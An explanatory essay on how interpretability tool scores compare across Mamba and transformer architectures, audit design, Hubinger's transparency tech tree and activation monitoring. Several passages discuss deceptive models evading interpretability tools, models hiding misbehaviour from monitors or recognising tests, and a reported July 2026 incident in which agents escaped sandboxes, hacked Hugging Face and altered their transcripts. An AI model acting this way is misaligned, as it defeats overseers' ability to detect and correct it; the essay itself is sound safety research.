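Any score that counts parts depends on how large the parts are. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) traces an induction circuit in Mamba that depends mainly on the memory of one layer out of 24, or 4%. The lower percentage doesn't show that Mamba's circuit is more compact, because the two circuits do different jobs and a Mamba layer is a much larger unit than an attention head.

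In a mixture of experts, a score can also depend on whether it is measured against all the experts or only the active ones. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and the router picks eight for each token. An explanation that covers four of those eight accounts for 3% of the layer's experts, or half of the active ones. A paper could correctly report either figure.

Some units in one architecture have no match in another. Wang and colleagues tried to match the MLP neurons in Pythia with their nearest equivalents in Mamba and found almost no similarity, which they had expected because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to these neurons. Sparse autoencoder features are defined the same way in both models, and most of them did have a similar counterpart. Comparing features therefore helps with the problem of mismatched units, but the result then depends on the dictionaries the autoencoders learned.

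### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

The September 2026 study, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, shows how much the dictionaries can matter. Its researchers ran Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the residual stream, about halfway through each model. They recorded only whether each feature was active on each token, and then compared every Mamba feature with every Pythia feature using the Jaccard similarity,

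$$J = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both features are active}}{\text{number of tokens on which at least one is active}}.$$

Each Mamba feature's score was its similarity to its best match in Pythia. Of the 12,288 Mamba features, 12,285 (99.98%) scored above 0.35, the researchers' threshold for classing a feature as aligned.

However, the highest score was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means they share about 58% of their tokens, and a score of 0.35 means they share about 52%. The researchers set the cut-offs after looking at the range of scores, and they say the categories describe the data and are not absolute standards.

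They also had no estimate of how well unrelated features would match. Chance could explain much of the similarity if the features are active often, since two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would have a similarity of about 0.38. Features in a good sparse dictionary should be active much less often. Repeating the whole search with Mamba's activations shifted to the wrong part of the text would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

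The unequal dictionaries could also have inflated the agreement. The researchers used a public one for Pythia, with 32,768 features, but had to train their own, smaller one for Mamba. Suppose each Pythia feature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the cut-off by accident, independently of the others. With $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N,$$

which is 71% for 12,288 candidates and 96% for 32,768. The share of "aligned" features would rise by 25 percentage points without any change in either model. Real features are not independent, so the size of the effect could be quite different, but a larger dictionary can only add candidates.

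Unequal dictionaries can exaggerate differences too. One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish text. The matching feature in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. The researchers suggest that Mamba's limited memory makes it combine unrelated patterns, but a small dictionary could have the same effect. They accept that only comparing equally expanded dictionaries could settle this.

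Wang and colleagues had already run a better-controlled comparison. They used Pythia-160m and Mamba-130m, which are close in size, were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. Both models have activation vectors of 768 numbers, so dictionaries of 24,576 features were the same size relative to those vectors. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations had the highest correlation with it over a million tokens. They then repeated the search with two other sets of features in place of Mamba's.

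| Features matched with Pythia's | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| From the same Pythia model, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| From another Pythia model, trained with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| From Mamba | 0.74 |

The score of 0.74 would be hard to interpret without the other two. The method scores well below 1 even on a single model, and switching to Mamba lowers the score by only 0.02 more than retraining Pythia does. This small difference is much stronger evidence of similarity than the 99.98%.

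Pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, while more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A dictionary with more simple features could therefore raise the average correlation without the models being any more alike. Features that neither dictionary captured might also differ more between the two architectures than the captured ones.

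### Scores that depend on the pipeline

Researchers could instead compare how well automatic descriptions fit each model's features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such scores are. They compared three sparse autoencoder designs and also varied the scoring pipeline, changing the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. In both models and on all four types of score, the pipeline choices accounted for more of the variation than the autoencoder design did.

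One of the scores is the correlation between a feature's real activations and the activations that a language model predicts from the description. To measure its reliability, the researchers used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score from run to run. For Pythia-160m, the reliability was 0.86 when only the wording of the descriptions changed and about zero when the random draw of examples changed. The ten best features in one draw were no more likely than chance to be the ten best in another.

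The study compared autoencoders, not model architectures, but a comparison of Mamba with a transformer would use the same kind of pipeline. Averages over many features varied less than the scores of single features, but the average for Pythia still ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the source of the text. If one paper reported 0.60 for Mamba and another reported 0.70 for a transformer, the choice of text could explain the whole gap. Running both models through one pipeline with several random draws would remove much of this uncertainty.

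### Softmax linear units

Comparisons are easier to interpret when researchers change one part of an architecture and keep performance about the same. Anthropic researchers did this in 2022 by replacing the activation function, the step that turns a neuron's input into its output, with a softmax linear unit:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

Here $x$ lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax gives each neuron a fraction that grows steeply with its input, and the fractions add up to 1. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps about 95% of its input. If all four have inputs of 1, each keeps only 25%. The function therefore favours features carried by one neuron over features spread across several.

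With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it restored the performance. Some of the researchers then read text samples for 600 neurons, half of them from ordinary models, without knowing which design each neuron came from. They quickly formed a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons from ordinary models and 60% of those from the changed models.

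This comparison used the same unit and the same judges for both designs, and the judging was blind. Its weakness is that the normalisation step can scale weak activations back up, so features spread across several neurons may still affect the output while being harder to notice.

### Circuit size at equal loss

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse and dense transformers that predict Python code about equally well. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

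To measure a circuit, they divided each model into nodes. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For each task, a program learned which nodes it could delete, meaning that it fixed their activations at their average over the training text. It looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The researchers then counted the remaining edges $E_k$ for each task $k$ and took the geometric mean:

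$$\text{circuit size} = \left(E_1 \times E_2 \times \cdots \times E_{20}\right)^{1/20}.$$

One huge circuit raises the geometric mean less than it raises the ordinary average. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary average is 505.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one, and this held for other target losses. The researchers retuned the deletion program for every model and task, so neither model was tested with settings chosen for the other. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

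Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from the definition of an edge. Nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so ten channels that feed ten neurons have 100 edges between them, even if most of those weights are too small to matter. The program deletes whole nodes, not individual edges, so these weak connections are still counted.

Circuit size also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the circuit. Gao and colleagues call it a proxy, and they interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. One of them counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A confirmed prediction like this is better evidence of understanding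 than a small number of edges.

Circuit size also doesn't measure how strongly each node activates. A node that only switches on and off is easier to explain than one whose exact value matters. When Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two values, the results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated the restriction better, which is the opposite of how the models ranked on circuit size.

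Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A comparison using equal computation would therefore pair a sparse model with a far more capable dense one.

The choice of unit matters just as much in a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, so a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would score 99.9% before anyone had explained a nonzero weight. The share of nonzero weights that can be explained is therefore the more useful figure.

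### Unequal ability and unequal effort

The softmax and weight-sparse studies matched their models' performance because a model's ability can raise or lower its score. A weaker model may be easier to explain because it does less, or harder because it relies on many unreliable shortcuts. Equal loss is only a rough match, since two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things. For a circuit comparison, it also helps to check that both models can do the task.

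Research effort is harder to match. Most methods come from work on transformers, as Barez and colleagues note, so a low score for Mamba may mainly mean that fewer people have worked on it. The score would still be a fair measure of how mature Mamba's tools are, but it wouldn't show that Mamba is harder to interpret. Testing that would require giving similar teams the same amount of time on each architecture. AI agents might make such an experiment affordable, although their training data probably covers transformers much more than Mamba.

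### A fair audit

An audit avoids some of these problems because it scores answers about a model's behaviour. A fair comparison of Mamba with a transformer could work like this:

1. Choose two models of similar size and ability that learned from the same text.
2. Plant the same behaviours in both, and check that the models show them equally often and confess to them equally rarely.
3. Spend the same effort on adapting the tools to each model, using behaviours that are not in the final test.
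4. Give the same auditor the same time, computing budget and number of attempts on each model.
5. Run the audits with and without the tools, and report the gain over the black-box baseline.

The same training examples would not be enough for the second step, because they might create a stronger habit in one architecture than in the other. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the strength of each planted behaviour in AuditBench by running the model through 50 scenarios and having a language model rate its responses. This check doesn't require activations, so it would work on Mamba too. How easily a model confesses also matters. The best black-box technique in AuditBench succeeded in 58.0% of attempts overall, but in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing.

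*Pando* (2026) controls the baseline by giving every auditing agent the same ten examples of a model's behaviour. The model is trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, following a hidden rule. Each example shows an input and the model's decision, and some agents also see a tool's output for those inputs. The agents then predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Comparing agents with and without the tool's output separates the tool's contribution from the information in the model's behaviour.

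Even a gain over a baseline can be ambiguous. Suppose the tools raise the success rate from 40% to 55% on Mamba and from 80% to 90% on the transformer. Mamba's tools add more percentage points (15 against 10) but achieve a smaller share of the possible improvement (25% against 50%). An audit report should therefore include all four success rates.

The number of behaviours also limits what the audit can show. If gains varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of 25 points, and each architecture had 14 behaviours, the difference between the average gains would have a standard error of

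$$25 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{14}} \approx 9.4 \text{ points}.$$

A difference of less than about 19 points could then easily be due to chance. The uncertainty would be smaller if the tools tended to help with the same behaviours in both models.

Nobody seems to have run the full comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted their behaviours in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, but that is another transformer. The closest attempt is *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), an earlier version of the study that planted false answers in Mamba. It compared the same probes on Mamba and a well-matched transformer across 11 tasks, but had no independent auditor and no black-box baseline for measuring the gain. Its averages can also mislead, because the multiplication task alone accounts for nearly half of the lead that one standard probe had on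 Mamba.

*The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) shows that a single audit can run unchanged on attention, state space, recurrent and hybrid models. It checks whether later text affects a model's output at an earlier position, which should never happen in a model that predicts the next token. The researchers inserted 24 such faults into each of eight models, and their audit located all 192. Inspecting the models' attention masks, which control the positions each token can attend to, caught none of them. These scores are easy to compare because the fault, unlike a hidden goal, has the same exact definition in every model.

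### Whether a common scale is possible

One view is that only scores on tasks, such as audits and forecasts, can be compared across architectures. An auditor either identifies a planted behaviour or does not, whatever the model's parts, so each success means the same thing for Mamba as for a transformer. On this view, loss recovered and circuit size can track progress within an architecture but should not be used to rank architectures.

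Task scores can also favour one architecture over another. An auditing agent may interpret attention patterns better than readings of a recurrent memory because more of its training text discusses them. AuditBench plants behaviours by training small additions to a model's weight matrices, and Mamba's matrices serve different functions from a transformer's. Gains on planted behaviours might also carry over to natural ones better in one architecture than in the other, in which case two tools with the same audit score would not be equally useful.

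Sceptics can argue that no common scale is possible. One architecture's tools might be good at finding circuits and another's at detecting hidden behaviours, and there is no neutral way to weigh those strengths against each other. If so, a separate profile for each architecture would be less misleading than a ranking.

Psychologists and political scientists have had a similar dispute. Strict invariance rarely holds in practice, and Christian Welzel and colleagues argue that the tests for it tend to reject measures on which groups really differ. They prefer to check whether a measure relates to other things in the expected way. Their critics reply that this check is valid only if the scores are already comparable.

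Interpretability researchers can plant a behaviour in a model, so they know what an audit should find, whereas psychologists cannot give someone a known amount of a trait. Doubts about comparing scores across architectures are therefore more convincing for counts of neurons and features than for audits. Researchers could also test internal scores such as loss recovered without assuming a common scale, by checking within each architecture whether tools that score higher improve audits more. If this were true of transformers but not of Mamba, a high score on Mamba would be poor evidence that its tools could help an auditor.

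## What a maturity rating entitles anyone to rely on

Whether a maturity rating justifies relying on a set of tools depends on which models and uses the rating covers. If researchers agreed that the tools for transformers are mature, a company might rely on them for its newest transformer, even though nobody has tested them on that model yet. It might also use tools that are good at debugging to conclude that a model has no hidden goals.

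### From one transformer to the next

Most interpretability tools combine a general method with numbers fitted to one model. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses a gradient calculation that works on any transformer, but the matrices it produces are only valid for the model they came from. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in the October *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, including positions whose gradients are so noisy that they corrupt the average. The new version groups similar activations in each layer, fits a matrix to each group and learns how to combine the matrices. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Anyone who used the old lens can switch to the new one, but it still has to be fitted to each model. A maturity rating for transformers can therefore cover the method,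 but not matrices that haven't been fitted yet.

Sparse autoencoders have the same limitation. Two transformers with the same architecture but different weights can represent the same feature as different directions, so a dictionary fitted to one won't usually work on the other. Retraining doesn't guarantee a stable result either. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an introduction for general readers, says that teams who mapped the same AI with sparse autoencoders got different results.

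Dictionaries transfer better when one model is a further-trained version of another. Companies usually make a chat model by further training a base model, which only continues text. In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda found that dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model reconstructed the chat versions' activations surprisingly well, but their dictionaries for Gemma 2B did not transfer.

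However, reconstruction quality is an average, so it can be high even when the dictionary misses what the extra training changed, which is often what an auditor wants to know. If that training taught the model to flatter users, a dictionary fitted beforehand might have no feature for flattery and still reconstruct nearly everything else. The 2025 auditing game gives some reason to worry about this, since the sparse autoencoder helped only when its training text included the planted documents.

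Cost is a bigger obstacle for cross-layer transcoders, the large dictionaries behind attribution graphs. Each feature needs one vector to read from its own layer, and one vector for every layer it writes to, which means its own and all later ones. With $L$ layers, $F$ features per layer and vectors of length $d$, the number of weights is about

$$Fd\left[L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right].$$

For the GPT-2 small transcoder described earlier, with vectors of 768 numbers, that comes to about 3.4 billion weights, compared with 117 million in the model it is meant to explain.

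The problem gets worse with depth, because the number of writing vectors grows with the square of the number of layers, while the model's size grows linearly. For a standard transformer with the proportions of GPT-2 small, the transcoder has about 40 times as many weights as the model's layers at 12 layers, and about 180 times as many at 64. Letting each feature write only to its own layer keeps the ratio near 11 at any depth, but a computation that spans several layers may then appear as several features. Researchers can also use fewer features and accept larger errors. Either way, a good result on GPT-2 small doesn't show that the same quality of explanation is practical for a frontier model.

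### Transcripts of thousands of tokens

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often over thousands of tokens. An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, so it covers a tiny part of the transcript. A sparse autoencoder also works on one token at a time. With 50 active features per token, a 10,000-token reply gives an investigator half a million activations to interpret. Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

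Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the mean of the residual stream over each conversation turn, so that each turn has only one set of active features. In one of their examples, a model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the right answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an investigator would want to know.

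The improvement held on turns 150 times longer than the training average. When a language model compared the two sets of features as descriptions of a turn, it preferred the averaged ones 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Averaging also dilutes anything brief. If a model considers deceiving the user on 20 tokens out of 10,000, those tokens contribute 0.2% of the average. Der and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and the method seems better suited to summarising a transcript than to checking it for a single brief problem.

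### Rating the architecture or rating the model

The best argument for rating architectures is that a company choosing a design, or a funder deciding where tools are lacking, needs an answer before anyone has trained the model. Rating every model separately also takes a lot of work, and the rating may arrive after the company has started using the model.

But a rating for an architecture needs a lot of evidence to support a conclusion about the next model. If a tool had worked on all five transformers in a random sample, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, by the same calculation as for the 14 behaviours in AuditBench. Supporting a rate of 90% would take 29 successes in a row. The calculation also assumes that the next model is chosen at random, but it is usually more capable than its predecessors, and its developer has often trained it differently.

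Companies face the same question when they assess models' safety. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in newer ones. It also lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

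OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. One reason is that more capable models are better at spotting the inconsistencies in an artificial test. An interpretability tool validated on models that rarely recognised tests might therefore perform differently on models that usually do.

A sensible compromise is to rate the architecture, state which model sizes and kinds of training the evidence covers, and require a short check before anyone relies on the rating for a new model. The check could be to refit the tools, plant a few behaviours in copies of the model, and see whether auditors still find them. The rating would help people choose which tools to try, and the check would provide most of the evidence about the new model.

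Even a good rating for a particular model doesn't help an investigator who can't run that model. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and that METR could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not query it either.

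The agents had looked into ways to fake, edit or delete those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Evidence from activations could have been valuable here because it would not have depended on what the agents wrote. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. Better tools would not have helped unless OpenAI had saved the activations or kept the model available.

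### Hubinger's eight levels

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) addresses the separate question of what people can use the tools for. It sets out eight levels and the order in which he expected researchers to need them.

| Level | What researchers can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Explain most of the main parts of a trained model |
| 2. Best-case training process | Explain why those parts developed during training |
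| 3. Best-case robust-to-training | Train a part to look a certain way to the tools, and have it really be that way |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Establish whether a property exists anywhere in a model |
| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Establish how such properties developed |
| 6. Worst-case robust-to-training, non-deceptive models | Reliably train a model to have, or lack, such properties |
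| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Detect deception even if the model tries to evade the tools |
| 8. Worst-case robust-to-training, deceptive models | Train the deception away |

By a deceptive model, Hubinger means one that understands its training well enough to play along with it, not merely one that can lie. The terms "best-case" and "worst-case" describe the kind of question a tool can answer. In a best-case question, the researcher picks a part of the model and asks what it does. A worst-case question is about the whole model, such as whether it contains deception anywhere. If $D(c)$ means that mechanism $c$ is deceptive, then finding deception requires one example, but ruling it out requires

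$$\text{not } D(c) \quad \text{for every mechanism } c \text{ in the model}.$$

Here a mechanism can be a combination of parts as well as a single part.

This is why a tool can be excellent at finding problems and poor at ruling them out. Researchers can confirm a problem it finds with an experiment, but when it finds nothing, that is reassuring only if the tool rarely misses problems. The circuit in GPT-2 small is a level 1 result, however thoroughly people test it. Hubinger recommends auditing games for working on level 4, because auditors who don't know what to look for have to consider the whole model. Current success rates in audits are far too low to qualify as level 4.

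Level 4 and 5 tools only work on models that are not deceptive, and developers can't use them to tell whether a model is deceptive. A developer with level 4 tools would therefore need level 7 tools to find out whether level 4 was enough.

Level 6 offers a possible way around this, which Hubinger calls precursor checking. Researchers would use the tools to prevent something that deception requires, instead of looking for deception itself. For example, a model that plans only a short way ahead might have no reason to behave well now in order to act differently later. This works only if deception depends on the precursor. The model might still cooperate with later versions of itself, and together they could act as if they planned far ahead.

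Hubinger expects deceptive models to be harder to handle than pressure from training. Training adjusts weights in small steps, which researchers may be able to follow. A capable model could evade researchers with a simple strategy, such as behaving well until something very strange happens, then reconsidering. It might not need to know how its own activations work, just as a person might learn to beat a lie detector by thinking differently. He acknowledges some counterpoints, including that training has more direct access to a model's internals than the model does, and usually far more computing power.

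The levels are also less distinct than they look in a table. Hubinger expected researchers to solve parts of several levels in a mixed order, so a "level 4" rating would always need a description of which properties the tools can check and how reliably.

### Whether a level carries over to another architecture

One reader of the essay objected that the tree ignores changes in the models. Researchers might reach level 6 quickly on convolutional networks trained on simple images, such as handwritten digits, but this might not help with transformers trained on language. If so, there is little reason to expect success on transformers to help with whatever replaces them. The reader tentatively concluded that nobody knows how well transparency carries over between model sizes, architectures and learning algorithms. Researchers would then have to keep up with the newest models while trying to reach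 higher levels, which could be much harder than progressing through a single tree.

Probes and steering have since worked on Mamba with little change, and researchers have traced circuits in it. But these are best-case results, and worst-case results should transfer less easily. The Mamba-2 experiment shows why, because "Seattle" vanished from the residual stream but stayed in the memory. Someone who missed the memory could still learn something true about one mechanism from the residual stream, but would be wrong to claim that the concept appeared nowhere in the model.

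*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* contains another partial answer. Level 4 tools have to work only on the kinds of models that ordinary training produces, and developers may choose an architecture that is easier to inspect if it remains competitive. On this view, a level can apply to just one architecture, as long as people build that one. A company that switches to a new design for speed would lose the level and have to qualify for it again.

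### One score or a profile

Suppose the tools for one architecture find the causes of 90% of known faults but detect only 10% of hidden goals, while the tools for another score 50% on both. Both sets average 50%, but the first is better for debugging and the second for audits. A profile would show the two scores separately.

A single overall score still has advantages, because a regulator can write a rule around it and a company can't report only the most flattering part of the profile. But using the lowest score as the overall rating, the remedy mentioned earlier for readiness levels, would fail tools that are adequate for debugging. A better rule would require anyone who cites a rating to name the intended use and report the score for that use.

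In their survey, Barez and colleagues favour something closer to a profile. Their framework evaluates claims about mechanisms on five dimensions and includes a protocol for using them together. They concede that the thresholds may be arbitrary. A threshold of 80% has no obvious justification over one of 75% or 85%, and an explanation that just passes may be hardly better than one that just fails.

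A threshold is less arbitrary if it comes from a particular decision. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden goal before an audit, and $q$ the highest probability that a developer would accept after an audit that finds nothing. Rearranging the earlier formula for partial searches gives the detection rate $c$ that the audit needs:

$$c \ge \frac{p-q}{p(1-q)}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, the audit must catch at least 91% of hidden goals when $q$ is 1%, and at least 99.1% when $q$ is 0.1%. People will disagree about $p$ and $q$, but it is better for them to argue about the risk than about what a good interpretability score looks like.

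Thresholds are also harder to rely on if models behave differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models which scored better on one of its tests also tended to do better in real use. But models that often reasoned about how an evaluator would judge them respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases. The test was useful for comparing models, but its scores did not accurately estimate how often models misbehave in practice. A threshold such as "fewer than one violation in 1,000" requires an accurate estimate of that rate.

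### Evidence for three uses

Developers might use interpretability tools to debug a model, monitor it or rule out hidden goals. A profile could specify different evidence for each:

| Use | What the tools must do | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Suggest causes of a known problem | Suggestions that experiments confirm, more often or more cheaply than with black-box methods |
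| Monitoring | Flag bad behaviour as it happens | Detection and false-alarm rates on the same model's real work, including cases that other monitors miss |
| Ruling out hidden goals | Show that no such goal exists anywhere | A known, very low miss rate that holds even if the model tries to evade the tools |

Debugging requires the least maturity, because a wrong suggestion mainly wastes time. A developer who suspects that some training examples are badly translated can look for them, as Anthropic did with the replies in Russian. The tools must still do better than a capable model guessing from a description of the problem.

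Monitoring requires reliable estimates of the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate. Suppose a company has 10 million conversations, 100 of which contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will produce 80 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Someone would have to investigate about 126 alerts to find each real case.

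As with audit tools, a monitor with a mediocre success rate can still be worth running if it catches what others miss. Developers also have to be careful about training a model to avoid the monitor's alerts, because the model may learn to hide the signs of misbehaviour instead of stopping. Hubinger's level 3 addresses this problem for individual parts of a model, and level 6 addresses it for whole models.

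*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, which had proved difficult, and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

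One reason for the shift is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes activation monitors more valuable but no more accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

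Ruling out hidden goals requires much more, and current practice falls well short. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

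To assess whether a model has unknown misalignment that pervades its behaviour, Anthropic combines experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to cause problems, an assessment of how it trained the new models, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. Several kinds of evidence are better than one if they have different weaknesses. But if the tools used on earlier models could not detect a certain kind of hidden goal, good experience with those models is no evidence that the goal was absent. The same tools would also miss that kind of goal in a new model, and the two results would look like independent confirmation.

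Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models become more capable, even if the architecture and the tools' performance stay the same.
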